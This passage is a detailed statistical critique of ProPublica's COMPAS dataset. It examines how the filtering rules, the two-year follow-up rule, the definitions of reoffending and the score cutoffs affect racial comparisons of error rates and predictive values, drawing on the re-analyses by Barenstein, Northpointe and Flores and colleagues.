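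Using charges may, however, exclude people who were screened soon after their arrest. If a charge carries the date of the offence, someone arrested in June for an offence in January would have no current offence under this rule, even if staff assessed the person the next day. ProPublica's filter would keep that person because it uses the jail date. The two rules can therefore exclude different people, and the rule of Rudin and colleagues is more likely to exclude people with long delays between offence and arrest.

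ProPublica also removed people whose current charge was an ordinary traffic offence, whereas Rudin and colleagues kept people with very minor charges but removed those charges from their histories. Because the two datasets differ in so many ways, their similar race coefficients are only indirect evidence that the thirty-day rule does little to distort the results.

### Wider and narrower windows

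There is no known published test of other window widths, but the counts are enough to calculate how small a wider window could make the gap in false positive rates. A wider window would keep everyone in the filtered file and restore some of the people removed. The gap would be smallest if it restored only the removed Black non-reoffenders with low scores and the removed white non-reoffenders with higher-risk labels. The false positive rates would then be 39 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, a gap of 13 points.

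The finding about positive predictive values is less secure, because the counts alone do not rule out a reversal at some intermediate window. If a wider window restored only the Black defendants whose higher-risk label was wrong and the white defendants whose higher-risk label was right, the values would be 60 percent for Black defendants and 64 percent for white defendants. Such a selection is unlikely, and the value for Black defendants is still higher when everyone is restored.

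A window narrower than thirty days could have a larger effect, because it would remove some of the 6,172 people used in every analysis of the filtered file. Based on Barenstein's figure of 69 percent, keeping only people assessed on the day they entered jail or the day after would leave about 5,000 of those in the two-year file. The column recording the days between screening and arrest is public, so a researcher could calculate the error rates for every width from one day to several months.

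### Descriptions that do not match the filter

ProPublica's explanation of the rule differs from its code. The note in its notebook, which Responsibly repeats, describes a limit of 30 days between the charge date and the arrest, but the code tests the time between the screening and the arrest. Someone charged promptly after an arrest but screened two months later would be within the limit described in the note, but the code would exclude them.

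In its methodology article, ProPublica described the 6,172 people as defendants who had reoffended within two years or had not been arrested for a new offence. In its reply to Northpointe, it said that the regression included only people with two years of data. ProPublica did not mention the thirty-day rule in either passage, although the rule removed 1,042 people who already met the two-year requirement as ProPublica applied it. Someone who read only one of these passages could conclude that the two-year requirement had reduced the file to 6,172 people.

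The documentation of mlr3fairness, a package for the statistical language R, contains several more errors. It gives the cutoff as 30 days or more, which would also exclude people at exactly 30 days, and it reverses the other filtering rules. For instance, it describes removing everyone whose reoffending value is *not* −1, which would leave nobody in the file. The packaged data have the usual 6,172 records, so these mistakes seem to affect only the description.

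mlr3fairness also explains a negative value as a screening that happened before the arrest, when it means the opposite. This could mislead a researcher who wanted to improve on ProPublica's filter by dropping arrests that came after the screening. Following the documentation, the researcher would delete the negative values, and with them everyone assessed the day after entering jail.

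## The two-year follow-up rule and the surplus of reoffenders

The thirty-day rule barely changes the base rate, but the follow-up rule ProPublica had already applied changed it a great deal. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The two-year file still includes people screened after that date, some as late as December 2014, and all of them had reoffended. Barenstein noticed them in 2019 after plotting the number of people in the file by screening date.

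### How 998 reoffenders entered the file without a comparison group

According to Barenstein, ProPublica kept anyone who had either been observed for at least two years outside jail and prison or committed a new offence within two years. Both conditions sound reasonable, because someone who reoffends after five months has reoffended within two years, whatever happens later, whereas someone with no new offence after 19 months might still commit one before the two years are up.

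The two-year follow-up rule creates a surplus of reoffenders among people screened less than two years before the records end. Suppose jail staff screened two people on 1 September 2014, 19 months before that end date. Police arrest one of them for a new offence in February 2015, and that person stays in the file. The other has no new offence by April 2016 and is dropped for having less than two years of follow-up. If ProPublica applies the same rule to everyone screened that day, only reoffenders remain in the file.

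The recorded rate of reoffending therefore jumps at the cutoff. It is between 35 and 38 percent for people screened in each quarter from January 2013 to March 2014, then 99 percent for the second quarter of 2014 and 100 percent for the last two quarters. The second-quarter rate is below 100 percent only because ProPublica kept non-reoffenders screened on 1 April. A prediction model trained on this file with the screening date as an input can use that date to identify 998 reoffenders almost perfectly, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

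These 998 people make up 31 percent of the 3,251 recorded as reoffending within two years. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica intended the rule or made a programming mistake.

### The correction and its effect on each measure

Barenstein's correction drops everyone screened after 1 April 2014. This leaves 6,216 people, 2,253 of whom reoffended within two years, and lowers the base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The correction doesn't restore the non-reoffenders ProPublica had removed, because the records don't show whether they went two years without reoffending.

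| Outcome within two years | Low | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend (same in both files) | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| Reoffended, two-year file | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Reoffended, screened after 1 April 2014 | 375 | 623 | 998 |
| Reoffended, corrected file | 841 | 1,412 | 2,253 |

The false positive rate is 1,282 divided by 3,963, or 32.3 percent. Both counts come from the first row, which covers only people who did not reoffend, so a correction that removes only reoffenders cannot change them.

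The false negative rate uses only reoffenders, so it could have changed. In the two-year file it is an average of the rates for the two groups of reoffenders, weighted by their size:

$$\frac{2{,}253}{3{,}251}\times 37.3\% + \frac{998}{3{,}251}\times 37.6\% = 37.4\%$$

Removing the surplus reoffenders changes the false negative rate only from 37.4 to 37.3 percent, because 62 percent of them had a higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the other reoffenders. The change could have been larger. The surplus reoffenders were screened after April 2014 and had between 15 and 24 months to reoffend before the records ended, so the group contains relatively quick reoffenders, who might have had higher scores.

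The positive predictive value mixes the two rows, and here the surplus matters. Its dependence on the base rate *p* is easiest to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, barely changes (1.935 before the correction and 1.937 after) because the two error rates barely change. The starting odds of reoffending, however, fall from 0.820 to 0.569. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.59 before the correction and 1.10 after it, so the positive predictive value falls from 61 percent to 52 percent, which means that only slightly more than half of the people labeled higher-risk reoffended.

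Low scores look better after the correction, since the share of low scorers who reoffended falls from 31 to 24 percent. The two changes nearly cancel in overall accuracy, which rises from 65.4 to 65.8 percent. The tool's ability to rank people is unchanged, because a ranking statistic compares the scores of reoffenders with those of non-reoffenders and does not depend on the number of people in each group.

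Correcting the data does change the level of risk behind a given score. Barenstein compared how many reoffenders and non-reoffenders had each score from 1 to 10. In the two-year file, reoffenders begin to outnumber non-reoffenders at a score slightly above 5, near the bottom of the medium band. In the corrected file, they do so at almost 7, near the top of the band.

### The corrected figures for Black and white defendants

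The same correction removes 557 Black and 322 white reoffenders.

| Measure | Black, two-year file | Black, corrected | White, two-year file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
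| Low scorers who reoffended | 35.0% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after correction for the surplus of reoffenders. The gap in false positive rates stays the same, and the gap in false negative rates grows by about one percentage point. Anyone who accepts unequal error rates as evidence of bias therefore has no reason to change their mind.

The correction weakens Northpointe's defence more, because it widens the gap in positive predictive values from 3.8 to 6.0 points. The original gap was 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the corrected gap is 2.7 times. The higher-risk label was still wrong more often for white defendants, which was not what Northpointe's critics were complaining about. In the corrected file, 349 of the 679 white defendants with that label did not reoffend.

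Most of the widening occurs because the surplus was proportionally larger among white reoffenders with a higher-risk label. People screened after April 2014 made up 35 percent of that group, compared with 29 percent of Black reoffenders with the same label. If both shares had been 31 percent, the corrected gap would have been about 4 points. The file therefore overstated the label's accuracy for both groups, and by more for white defendants.

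The correction also slightly increases the share of the gap in false positive rates that is attributed to base rates. In Chouldechova's equation, the factor for the difference in base rates rises from 1.63 to 1.73, because the surplus had inflated the odds of reoffending by 50 percent for white defendants and 41 percent for Black defendants.

The filtered file has the same surplus of reoffenders, but correcting it should change the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression little. In the two-year file, the correction leaves the Black-to-white odds ratio for a higher-risk label unchanged among non-reoffenders and raises it only from 2.35 to 2.46 among reoffenders. Rudin and colleagues' rebuilt data, which Barenstein thought might have avoided the mistake, also gave a race coefficient close to ProPublica's.

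### Time spent in custody

A smaller version of the same imbalance remains in the corrected file. For people with no new offence, ProPublica subtracted any time in jail or prison for the original offence before checking whether two years had passed. Someone screened in February 2014 who then served four months would have spent only about 22 months outside custody by April 2016. ProPublica kept such a person only if there was a new offence.

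To measure the effect, Barenstein calculated, for each screening date, the share of non-reoffenders with at least two years outside custody. The share peaks at about 92 percent, falls to 88 percent by mid-January 2014, and then drops quickly to 71 percent at the start of April. An earlier cutoff in January would therefore treat reoffenders and non-reoffenders more equally. When Barenstein moved the cutoff to 15 January, the base rate rose from 36.2 to 36.3 percent.

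That eases concern about the choice of date, but not about the people in custody. ProPublica had already removed them from the file, so moving the cutoff does not bring back the 8 to 12 percent of non-reoffenders missing from the earlier months. If a tenth of the people with no new offence are missing, restoring them would lower the base rate to about 34 percent.

Unlike the surplus of reoffenders, these missing people could affect the false positive rate. People held in custody for a long time probably have longer criminal records and higher scores, in which case the published false positive rates are too low for both groups. The racial gap would shrink but remain even if a tenth of non-reoffenders were missing from each group, all the missing Black defendants had low scores and all the missing white defendants had higher-risk labels. The false positive rates would then be 40 percent for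 Black defendants and 31 percent for white defendants. If the missing people resembled the others with the same outcome and race, the rates would stay at 45 and 23 percent.

Whether these people belong in the calculation is debatable. A person who spends most of the follow-up period in prison has little opportunity to reoffend in the community, so calling that person a false positive would count an untestable prediction as an error.

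ProPublica also treated custody inconsistently. It did not count custody as time in which a non-reoffender could have reoffended, but an offence committed there could still make someone a reoffender. Barenstein estimates that fewer than 2 percent of reoffenders committed their new offence while in custody for the original one, and that dropping them would lower the base rate by less than a percentage point. In the pretrial file of 11,757 people, 63 have a spell outside prison with a negative length, which is impossible. ProPublica and Barenstein both added these negative values to each person's total time outside, but there are too few to matter.

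### Critics who used the same file

ProPublica's opponents did not notice the surplus either. Barenstein points out that Northpointe used ProPublica's datasets in its critique, so some of its results were biased too. Northpointe preferred to measure accuracy by the share of people whose label turned out to be wrong. Among people labeled higher-risk, this share was 39 percent in the uncorrected data and should have been 48 percent.

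In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp used the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the filtered file and described the data as having a two-year follow-up. They argued that unequal average scores are not evidence of bias if a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups, the standard psychologists apply to educational tests. They found that 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants with low scores were rearrested. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent for high scores.

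All six rates are probably too high because they come from a file with surplus reoffenders. Flores and colleagues' comparison of ranking accuracy is more reliable. They found that the score ranked pairs correctly 69 percent of the time for white defendants and 70 percent for Black defendants. The surplus would distort this comparison only if the extra reoffenders had unusual scores.

Flores and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict reoffending from age, sex, race and the ten-point score. Black defendants' odds of reoffending were 1.09 times those of white defendants with the same score, age and sex, a difference that was not statistically significant. A surplus of reoffenders that is equally large at every score and in every racial group changes only the constant in a logistic regression, not the other coefficients. In this file, the surplus was larger for white defendants, which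 lowers the estimated odds ratio for Black defendants. If the proportions in the filtered file match those in the two-year file, the corrected odds ratio would be about 1.16, close to the threshold of significance. Flores and colleagues' conclusion that a score means roughly the same for both groups probably still holds, though the support for it is weaker than they reported.

### Using everyone's observed time

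Discarding everyone screened after April 2014 is simple but wastes data. A person screened in September 2014 who had no new offence by April 2016 was followed for 19 months, but a two-year table cannot include that record. Statisticians call such a record censored, meaning that the time to reoffending is known only to be longer than the time observed.

Survival analysis uses these records for as long as they last. At each moment it considers only the people still at risk, meaning those whom the records still cover and who have not yet reoffended. The Kaplan–Meier method, the most common version, estimates the share of people who have not reoffended by time *t* as

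$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of people who reoffend at time *t<sub>i</sub>* and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number at risk just before it.

A hypothetical jail screens 50 people two years before the records end and another 50 one year before. In each group, 10 people reoffend during the first year. Of the 40 people left in the earlier group, 6 reoffend during the second year. The other 40 people in the later group are censored after one year, when the records end.

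| Method | Calculation | Estimated two-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's rule | 26 reoffenders out of 60 people kept | 43% |
| Barenstein's correction | 16 reoffenders out of the 50 screened earlier | 32% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1 − (80/100 × 34/40) | 32% |

The second and third methods agree, but Kaplan–Meier estimates the first-year rate from 100 people instead of 50. In the real data, Barenstein obtained a two-year rate of 34.2 percent from the 10,331 people ProPublica had before it applied the follow-up rule. The rate was 45.9 percent in the two-year file and 36.8 percent in the corrected file. Barenstein attributed the difference between 34.2 and 36.8 percent to the different screening dates in those two datasets. The corrected file is also missing non-reoffenders because of time in custody, which would also raise its rate.

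Kaplan–Meier assumes that people leave observation for reasons unrelated to their risk of reoffending. This is fairly reasonable when observation ends because the records end, since the same end date applies to everyone. It is less reasonable when people leave because they are imprisoned, since courts are more likely to imprison people with serious criminal records.

A researcher could also use survival curves to estimate the false positive rate without dropping anyone. If *r* is the share of a group labelled higher risk, and *S<sub>H</sub>* and *S<sub>L</sub>* are the shares of higher-risk and low scorers who have not reoffended after two years, then

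$$\text{FPR}=\frac{r\,S_H}{r\,S_H+(1-r)\,S_L}$$

Calculating this separately for Black and white defendants would directly test whether the treatment of time in custody distorts ProPublica's best-known result.

### ProPublica's Cox model

ProPublica ran a survival analysis on 10,314 people in 2016. It counted each person as at risk from the screening date until a new offence or 1 April 2016, whichever came first, excluding time in custody. This analysis didn't need the rule that created the surplus of reoffenders.

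The analysis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares how quickly groups reoffend. The hazard is the rate of reoffending at a given moment among people still at risk, and the model assumes that the ratio between two groups' hazards stays constant over time. People with high scores reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's own validation study. With the three score bands as the predictor, the model ranked pairs of defendants correctly 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in Northpointe's study. The figure was almost identical for white defendants (62.5 percent) and Black defendants (62.3 percent).

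Northpointe objected that some people's time intervals overlapped, so the model could count the same days twice. ProPublica admitted the error but found that it affected only four of the 10,985 people in its analysis of violent reoffending, too few to change the result.

A second version of the model allowed the effect of a score to differ by race. ProPublica reported that high-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants, and concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups. The published coefficients can also be used to compare the rates for Black and white defendants in the same score band, which changes how that conclusion should be interpreted.

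| Score band | White defendants | Black defendants | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

*Rates of reoffending relative to white defendants with low scores.*

The ratio of high scorers' reoffending rate to low scorers' is smaller for Black defendants because their low scorers reoffended comparatively often. Black defendants reoffended faster than white defendants in every score band. ProPublica told Northpointe that the opposite was true of defendants with higher scores after correcting for factors such as age and prior crimes, but the published Cox model includes none of these factors.

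Flores and colleagues criticized the same result on statistical grounds. The difference between the two ratings had a p-value of about 0.057, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. They argued that with more than 10,000 people the threshold should have been 0.001, since trivial differences become significant in large samples, and that effect size matters more than significance. The criticism is fair, but the 32 percent higher rate among Black low scorers would pass even their stricter test, because its coefficient is 4.6 times its standard error. ProPublica's model therefore gives stronger evidence that a low score understated the risk of Black defendants, relative to white defendants, than that a high score overstated it.

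### Racial differences in the time to reoffending

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) compares whole survival curves to test whether Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS band reoffend at the same pace and, if not, when the difference appears. The revised version of the study has a sample of 8,690 people. The study counts rearrest for a crime as the event of interest and treats a return to custody for a non-criminal violation, such as a breach of probation, as censoring.

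The comparison rests on a causal model in which a person's circumstances (housing, work, social support) may influence both the score and the time to reoffending, while race has no direct effect on that time. A further assumption is that the score captures all the relevant information about the person, though possibly in a biased way. If circumstances had no direct effect on reoffending either, Black and white defendants in the same score band should have identical curves. A difference between the curves would then be evidence that something beyond the score affects reoffending.

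They used the log-rank test to compare the curves. If Black defendants make up 55 percent of the low scorers still at risk on a given day, they should account for about 55 percent of that day's rearrests. The test adds up the differences between observed and expected rearrests over the follow-up period and checks whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

In the medium and high bands, Han and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white defendants at any length of follow-up. In the low band, Black defendants reoffended faster. The difference became significant after about seven months in an earlier version of the study, and after about nine in the revised one. The pattern was the same for the violent recidivism score. They attribute it to unequal access to housing, jobs and support, which builds up over time, but they had no data on any of these, so they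 could not test this explanation.

The racial difference in reoffending among low scorers is well supported. It agrees with ProPublica's Cox model and appears even in the corrected two-year table, where 27.5 percent of Black and 21.6 percent of white low scorers reoffended. The claim that the difference emerges only after several months has much weaker support. Few people have reoffended in the first weeks, so the log-rank test has little power then. Even a difference that existed from the first day and stayed the same size would become significant only once enough rearrests had accumulated. The test also works best when the ratio of the hazards is constant, not when an effect builds up over time.

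Even without differences in life after release, Black and white defendants in the low band could reoffend at different rates because the band covers scores from 1 to 4. ProPublica's charts show white defendants concentrated at the lowest scores and Black defendants spread evenly across the scale, so the average Black defendant in the low band probably had a higher score than the average white one. COMPAS would then predict some difference in reoffending. Flores and colleagues' regression is consistent with this explanation, because the racial difference nearly disappeared when they held age, sex and the exact score constant. Comparing survival curves at each score, instead of within bands, would show how much of the difference among low scorers remains.

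## What counts as reoffending and what counts as high risk

The thirty-day rule and the follow-up rule determine who appears in the two-by-two table. Each person's cell depends on how ProPublica turned court records into a yes or no for reoffending, and a score from 1 to 10 into a yes or no for higher risk.

### Which new charges count

ProPublica borrowed its definition of recidivism from Northpointe, whose 2009 validation study had counted "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". ProPublica took this to mean an offence that led to a jail booking and happened after the crime for which the person was scored. It did not count traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, or later charges for crimes that predated the screening. ProPublica also took its two-year window from Northpointe, whose guide describes the score as a prediction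 of any new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.

The definition still covers offences of very different seriousness. Angwin and colleagues gave driving with an expired licence as an example of a misdemeanour that counted. If police charge a defendant scored as higher risk with that offence, the prediction counts as correct, just as it would for a robbery. ProPublica published separate error rates only for violent offences, so its figures do not show how much of the general base rate consists of minor charges.

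### Arrests as a stand-in for offending

ProPublica described the outcome inconsistently. Its general reply to Northpointe referred to the 51 percent of Black defendants "who actually did commit crimes" and the 39 percent of white defendants "who actually went on to be arrested", although both figures measure the same outcome. Responsibly describes the column more carefully, as showing whether a person was "accused of a crime within two years". Accusations don't always match offences, because people commit offences that police never discover and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing.

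Barenstein notes that the amount and aggressiveness of policing may affect the recorded reoffending rate. Flores and colleagues list their reliance on new arrests as a limitation. Neither study had a measure of offending independent of arrest, so the size of the distortion is unknown, and its direction depends on which mistakes are more common in which group. The table below shows three possibilities, on the assumption that the wrongly recorded people have the same mix of labels as the recorded reoffenders of their race.

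| Assumption | Black false positive rate | White false positive rate | Black positive predictive value | White positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records are correct | 44.8% | 23.5% | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Records miss a quarter of white reoffenders | 44.8% | 15.5% | 63.0% | 78.8% |
| One in ten recorded Black reoffenders did not offend | 47.4% | 23.5% | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| Records miss a quarter of Black reoffenders | 30.0% | 23.5% | 84.0% | 59.1% |

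If the records missed a quarter of white reoffenders and no Black ones, the true base rates would be about equal, at 52 percent for white defendants and 51 percent for Black defendants. Unequal policing would explain the entire recorded difference in reoffending. The gap in false positive rates would be wider than ProPublica reported, and Northpointe's defence would also fail, because a higher-risk label would be much more accurate for white defendants than for Black defendants. Wrongful arrests of Black defendants would distort these comparisons in the same direction.

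Missed offences by Black defendants would have the opposite effect. This could happen if victims in heavily policed neighbourhoods were less willing to report crimes. But it would take a very large error to close the gap in false positive rates entirely. About 500 of the 805 Black defendants counted as false positives would have to have reoffended without being charged, while none of the white defendants counted as false positives had done so.

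Policing can also affect the scores, because COMPAS uses criminal history. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, both their scores and their recorded reoffending go up, which makes the scores look accurate. The scores may also influence the outcome they predict. Barenstein cites a working paper by Cowgill, who found that judges sometimes use COMPAS scores in bail decisions and that "longer bailtime" affects later recidivism.

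The recorded racial difference in reoffending is larger, in relative terms, when only violent offences count. In ProPublica's error tables, 13.9 percent of Black and 9.1 percent of white defendants reoffended violently, a ratio of 1.53, compared with 1.31 for all offences. This is some evidence that police discretion in minor cases is not the main source of the difference, because police probably have more discretion over an expired licence than over a robbery, which a victim usually reports. Bias in how police handle violent crime could still contribute.

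### Two files for violent reoffending

For violent recidivism, ProPublica used the FBI's definition, which includes murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. It tested COMPAS's separate violence score on two sets of people, which differ in how they treat defendants who committed only non-violent offences after screening, such as someone charged with theft a year later. The error tables cover 6,454 people and count these defendants as not having reoffended violently. A smaller file of 4,743 people leaves them out, as Barenstein points out. ProPublica released only the smaller file in ready-made form, though researchers can reconstruct the larger one.

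ProPublica's regression for the violence score used 4,020 people, who seem to be those left in the smaller file after the thirty-day rule. Of these, 652 reoffended violently and 3,368 did not. The 3,368 figure almost matches the 3,363 people in the filtered file with no new offence of any kind.

Dropping non-violent reoffenders makes the violence score look better. Suppose that of 1,000 defendants, 100 reoffend violently, 300 reoffend non-violently and 600 do not reoffend. The tool labels 50 of the first group, 120 of the second and 120 of the third as higher risk. With the non-violent reoffenders included, the false positive rate is 240 out of 900, or 27 percent, and the positive predictive value is 50 out of 290, or 17 percent. Without them, the false positive rate falls to 20 percent and the positive predictive value rises to 29 percent. The false negative rate is 50 percent either way.

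The published figures show the same rise in recorded violent reoffending. Flores and colleagues analysed 3,967 Black and white defendants, apparently from the smaller file without the thirty-day rule. Their base rate implies that about 3,290 of them had no violent reoffence, and the two-year file has 3,283 Black and white defendants with no reoffence at all.

| Share who reoffended violently | Black, larger file | White, larger file | Black, smaller file | White, smaller file |
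|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13.9% | 9.1% | 21% | 12% |
| Low scores | 9.1% | 7.1% | 13% | 9% |
| Medium scores | 20.7% (with high) | 16.8% (with high) | 27% | 22% |
| High scores | – | – | 47% | 38% |

The racial gap in the base rate nearly doubles, from 5 to 9 percentage points. More Black than white defendants had a new offence, so leaving out non-violent offences reduces the total for Black defendants more.

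ProPublica's best-known results on violence come from the larger file and so avoid this problem. Among people who did not reoffend violently, 38 percent of Black and 18 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among violent reoffenders, 38 percent of Black and 63 percent of white defendants had a low score. *Machine Bias* also reported that only 20 percent of people predicted to commit violent crimes did so. That number is correct for the larger file, but "predicted" includes everyone with a medium score. Only 11 percent of all defendants reoffended violently, and people with higher-risk labels were 2.5 times as likely to do so as people with low scores.

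The regression result is less secure. After adjusting for other factors, including violent reoffending, Black defendants had 1.93 times the odds of a higher violence score. But the sample excludes non-violent reoffenders, so the regression compares violent reoffenders only with people who had no new offence. ProPublica did not publish the same regression with non-violent reoffenders included, and including them could raise or lower the race coefficient.

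The files have also confused people who reused them. In August 2016, the GitHub user abegong (2016) posted an analysis that compared the violence score with general reoffending. Jeff Larson of ProPublica pointed out the mistake in a comment and recommended the published violent file for studying that score. This seems to be the file without the non-violent reoffenders.

### Where to cut the score

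ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as high risk. The obvious alternative is to count only the scores in the "high" category, which are 8 and above. Flores and colleagues published full tables for both cutoffs, using the Black and white defendants in the filtered file.

| Measure | Black, medium or high | White, medium or high | Black, high only | White, high only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 641 / 1,514 = 42.3% | 282 / 1,281 = 22.0% | 211 / 1,514 = 13.9% | 61 / 1,281 = 4.8% |
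| False negative rate | 473 / 1,661 = 28.5% | 408 / 822 = 49.6% | 1,027 / 1,661 = 61.8% | 660 / 822 = 80.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 65.0% | 59.5% | 75.0% | 72.6% |

The stricter cutoff brings the positive predictive values closer together, but both error rates still favour white defendants. The tool now misses most reoffenders in both groups, including four out of five white reoffenders.

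ProPublica reported that under the stricter cut, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labeled high risk, with rates of 16 and 5 percent in the two-year file. It told Northpointe that the stricter cut made the disparity "starker". That is true of the ratio of the false positive rates, which rises from 1.9 to 2.9 in the filtered file, but the difference between the rates falls from 20 to 9 percentage points.

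The ratio grows because the stricter cutoff removes a larger share of the white false positives. Of the white non-reoffenders with a medium or high score, 22 percent had a high one, compared with 33 percent of the Black non-reoffenders, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.5. The difference shrinks because both rates are low. With 13.9 percent of Black non-reoffenders labeled high risk, the gap cannot exceed 13.9 points.

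Among defendants who did not reoffend, the stricter cut increases the relative racial disparity in wrong high-risk labels but reduces it in correct classifications. Under ProPublica's cut, 78 percent of white and 58 percent of Black non-reoffenders correctly avoided the label, a ratio of 1.35. Under the stricter cut, the figures are 95 and 86 percent, a ratio of 1.11. The difference between the two rates is more useful for judging how many people a policy would affect. Among 1,000 non-reoffenders of each race, ProPublica's cut wrongly labels 203 more Black than white defendants, and the stricter cut 92 more.

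Northpointe objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rate and the share of labels that were wrong. The company was right about both: under ProPublica's cut, the false positive rate for Black defendants is three times as high as when only high scores count, and 35 percent of their labels are wrong instead of 25 percent. ProPublica called the objection incorrect and pointed to the threefold disparity. Moving the cut does not remove that disparity, as ProPublica said, but Northpointe had objected to the level of the errors.

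Flores and colleagues objected more broadly that COMPAS estimates probabilities in three bands, whereas ProPublica treated it as a tool that declares who will reoffend. They cited guidance that analysts should test a three-band tool at both cutoffs between bands, and concluded that doing so gave "a somewhat different pattern of results". Their tables show different numbers at the two cutoffs but the same racial pattern. ProPublica had already tried the stricter cutoff, although it published only the false positive rates for it.

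ProPublica defended its cutoff by quoting Northpointe's guide, which says medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies". Larson added in the GitHub discussion that an agency will choose a threshold and impose more consequences above it, and that medical researchers routinely evaluate prognostic scores this way. There is some evidence that the bands matter in practice: according to Barenstein, Cowgill found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between them. If judges respond at both boundaries, neither two-way table describes the full effect of a score, and researchers should choose between the tables based on the decision they want to study.

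### Northpointe's re-analysis

Northpointe's critique, by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, used ProPublica's data and made its main comparison of errors at the same cut, between low and medium risk. Northpointe compared positive predictive values and also plotted a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each race. An ROC curve shows the share of reoffenders labelled higher risk against the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk, at every possible cut. The curves for Black and white defendants were very similar, which Northpointe took as evidence that the score was equally accurate for both.

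ProPublica replied that Northpointe had smoothed the curves. Smoothing suits a continuous measure, but COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. ProPublica said the unsmoothed curves differed visibly. The tables from Flores and colleagues give two unsmoothed points for each race.

| Group and cut | Non-reoffenders with the label | Reoffenders with the label |
|---|---|---|
| White, high only | 4.8% | 19.7% |
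| Black, high only | 13.9% | 38.2% |
| White, medium or high | 22.0% | 50.4% |
| Black, medium or high | 42.3% | 71.5% |

All four points fit on a single smooth curve, which supports Northpointe's claim that the score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders about equally well in each group. The error rates can still differ because the same cutoff falls at a different place on the curve for each race. For Black defendants, it labels a larger share of reoffenders as high risk, but also a larger share of non-reoffenders.

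This may be what Northpointe meant when it complained that ProPublica should have called the comparison of true and false positive rates "inconclusive". When one group has higher rates of both, deciding which result is better requires a judgement about how to weigh missed reoffenders against people wrongly labelled high risk. ProPublica answered that it was asking a different question, whether higher scores fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Larson also noted that Northpointe's own tables of error rates showed a higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

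ProPublica claimed that higher-scoring Black defendants were less risky than comparable white defendants. Larson said this claim came from a Cox model that controlled for age, sex and criminal record, which is separate from the model in ProPublica's methodology article. Even if the result is correct, it does not contradict Northpointe's figures, which are not adjusted for these factors.

### The re-analysis by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

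Flores and colleagues kept ProPublica's code for preparing the variables but used the full ten-point score instead of two labels. They checked it for bias the way psychologists check educational tests.

The first test compared ranking accuracy, which was nearly equal by race for general reoffending. For violent reoffending, the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 68 percent of the time for white defendants and 70 percent for Black defendants. A second index measured how well the three risk bands separated people with different rates of reoffending. For general reoffending, the index was 0.65 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. For violent reoffending, it was 0.47 and 0.64, so the violence bands were less informative for white defendants.

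They then fitted four logistic regressions for each outcome to check whether the relationship between score and reoffending had the same slope and starting level for both races. With only age and sex held constant, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of general reoffending that white defendants had. Adding the score reduced this ratio to 1.09. Each additional point multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.30, and this slope was almost identical for Black and white defendants.

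The result for violent reoffending is weaker than Flores and colleagues suggest. Black defendants' odds of violent reoffending were 1.24 times those of white defendants with the same score, age and sex, a difference they described as insignificant. But the fit statistics they published for the models with and without race imply a p-value of about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above their stricter one of 0.001. The smaller violent file may exaggerate the difference, because it leaves out more Black than white defendants. In the larger file, Black defendants' rate of violent reoffending is still 1.28 times the white rate among low scorers and 1.23 times among those with higher-risk labels. The data used in both re-analyses also contain the surplus of reoffenders.

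None of these tests refutes ProPublica's finding about error rates, which Flores and colleagues reproduced.

### Whether pretrial defendants were the right people to study

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scores on pretrial defendants, although Northpointe had developed them for people under supervision after their cases were decided. They thought this objection alone was enough to discredit the study. The 2009 validation study described the scores as predictions for probationers. Pretrial tools usually predict different outcomes, such as failure to appear in court, which ProPublica did not count as reoffending. Northpointe separately questioned whether the defendants' legal status was clear.

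ProPublica replied that the county's data recorded each person's legal status at the time of scoring, and again pointed out that Broward used COMPAS before trial. That use is a good reason to study pretrial scores, because their errors affect defendants whether or not the developer intended it. ProPublica's two-year measure of reoffending fits that use less well, because a pretrial release decision mainly concerns the months until the case ends.

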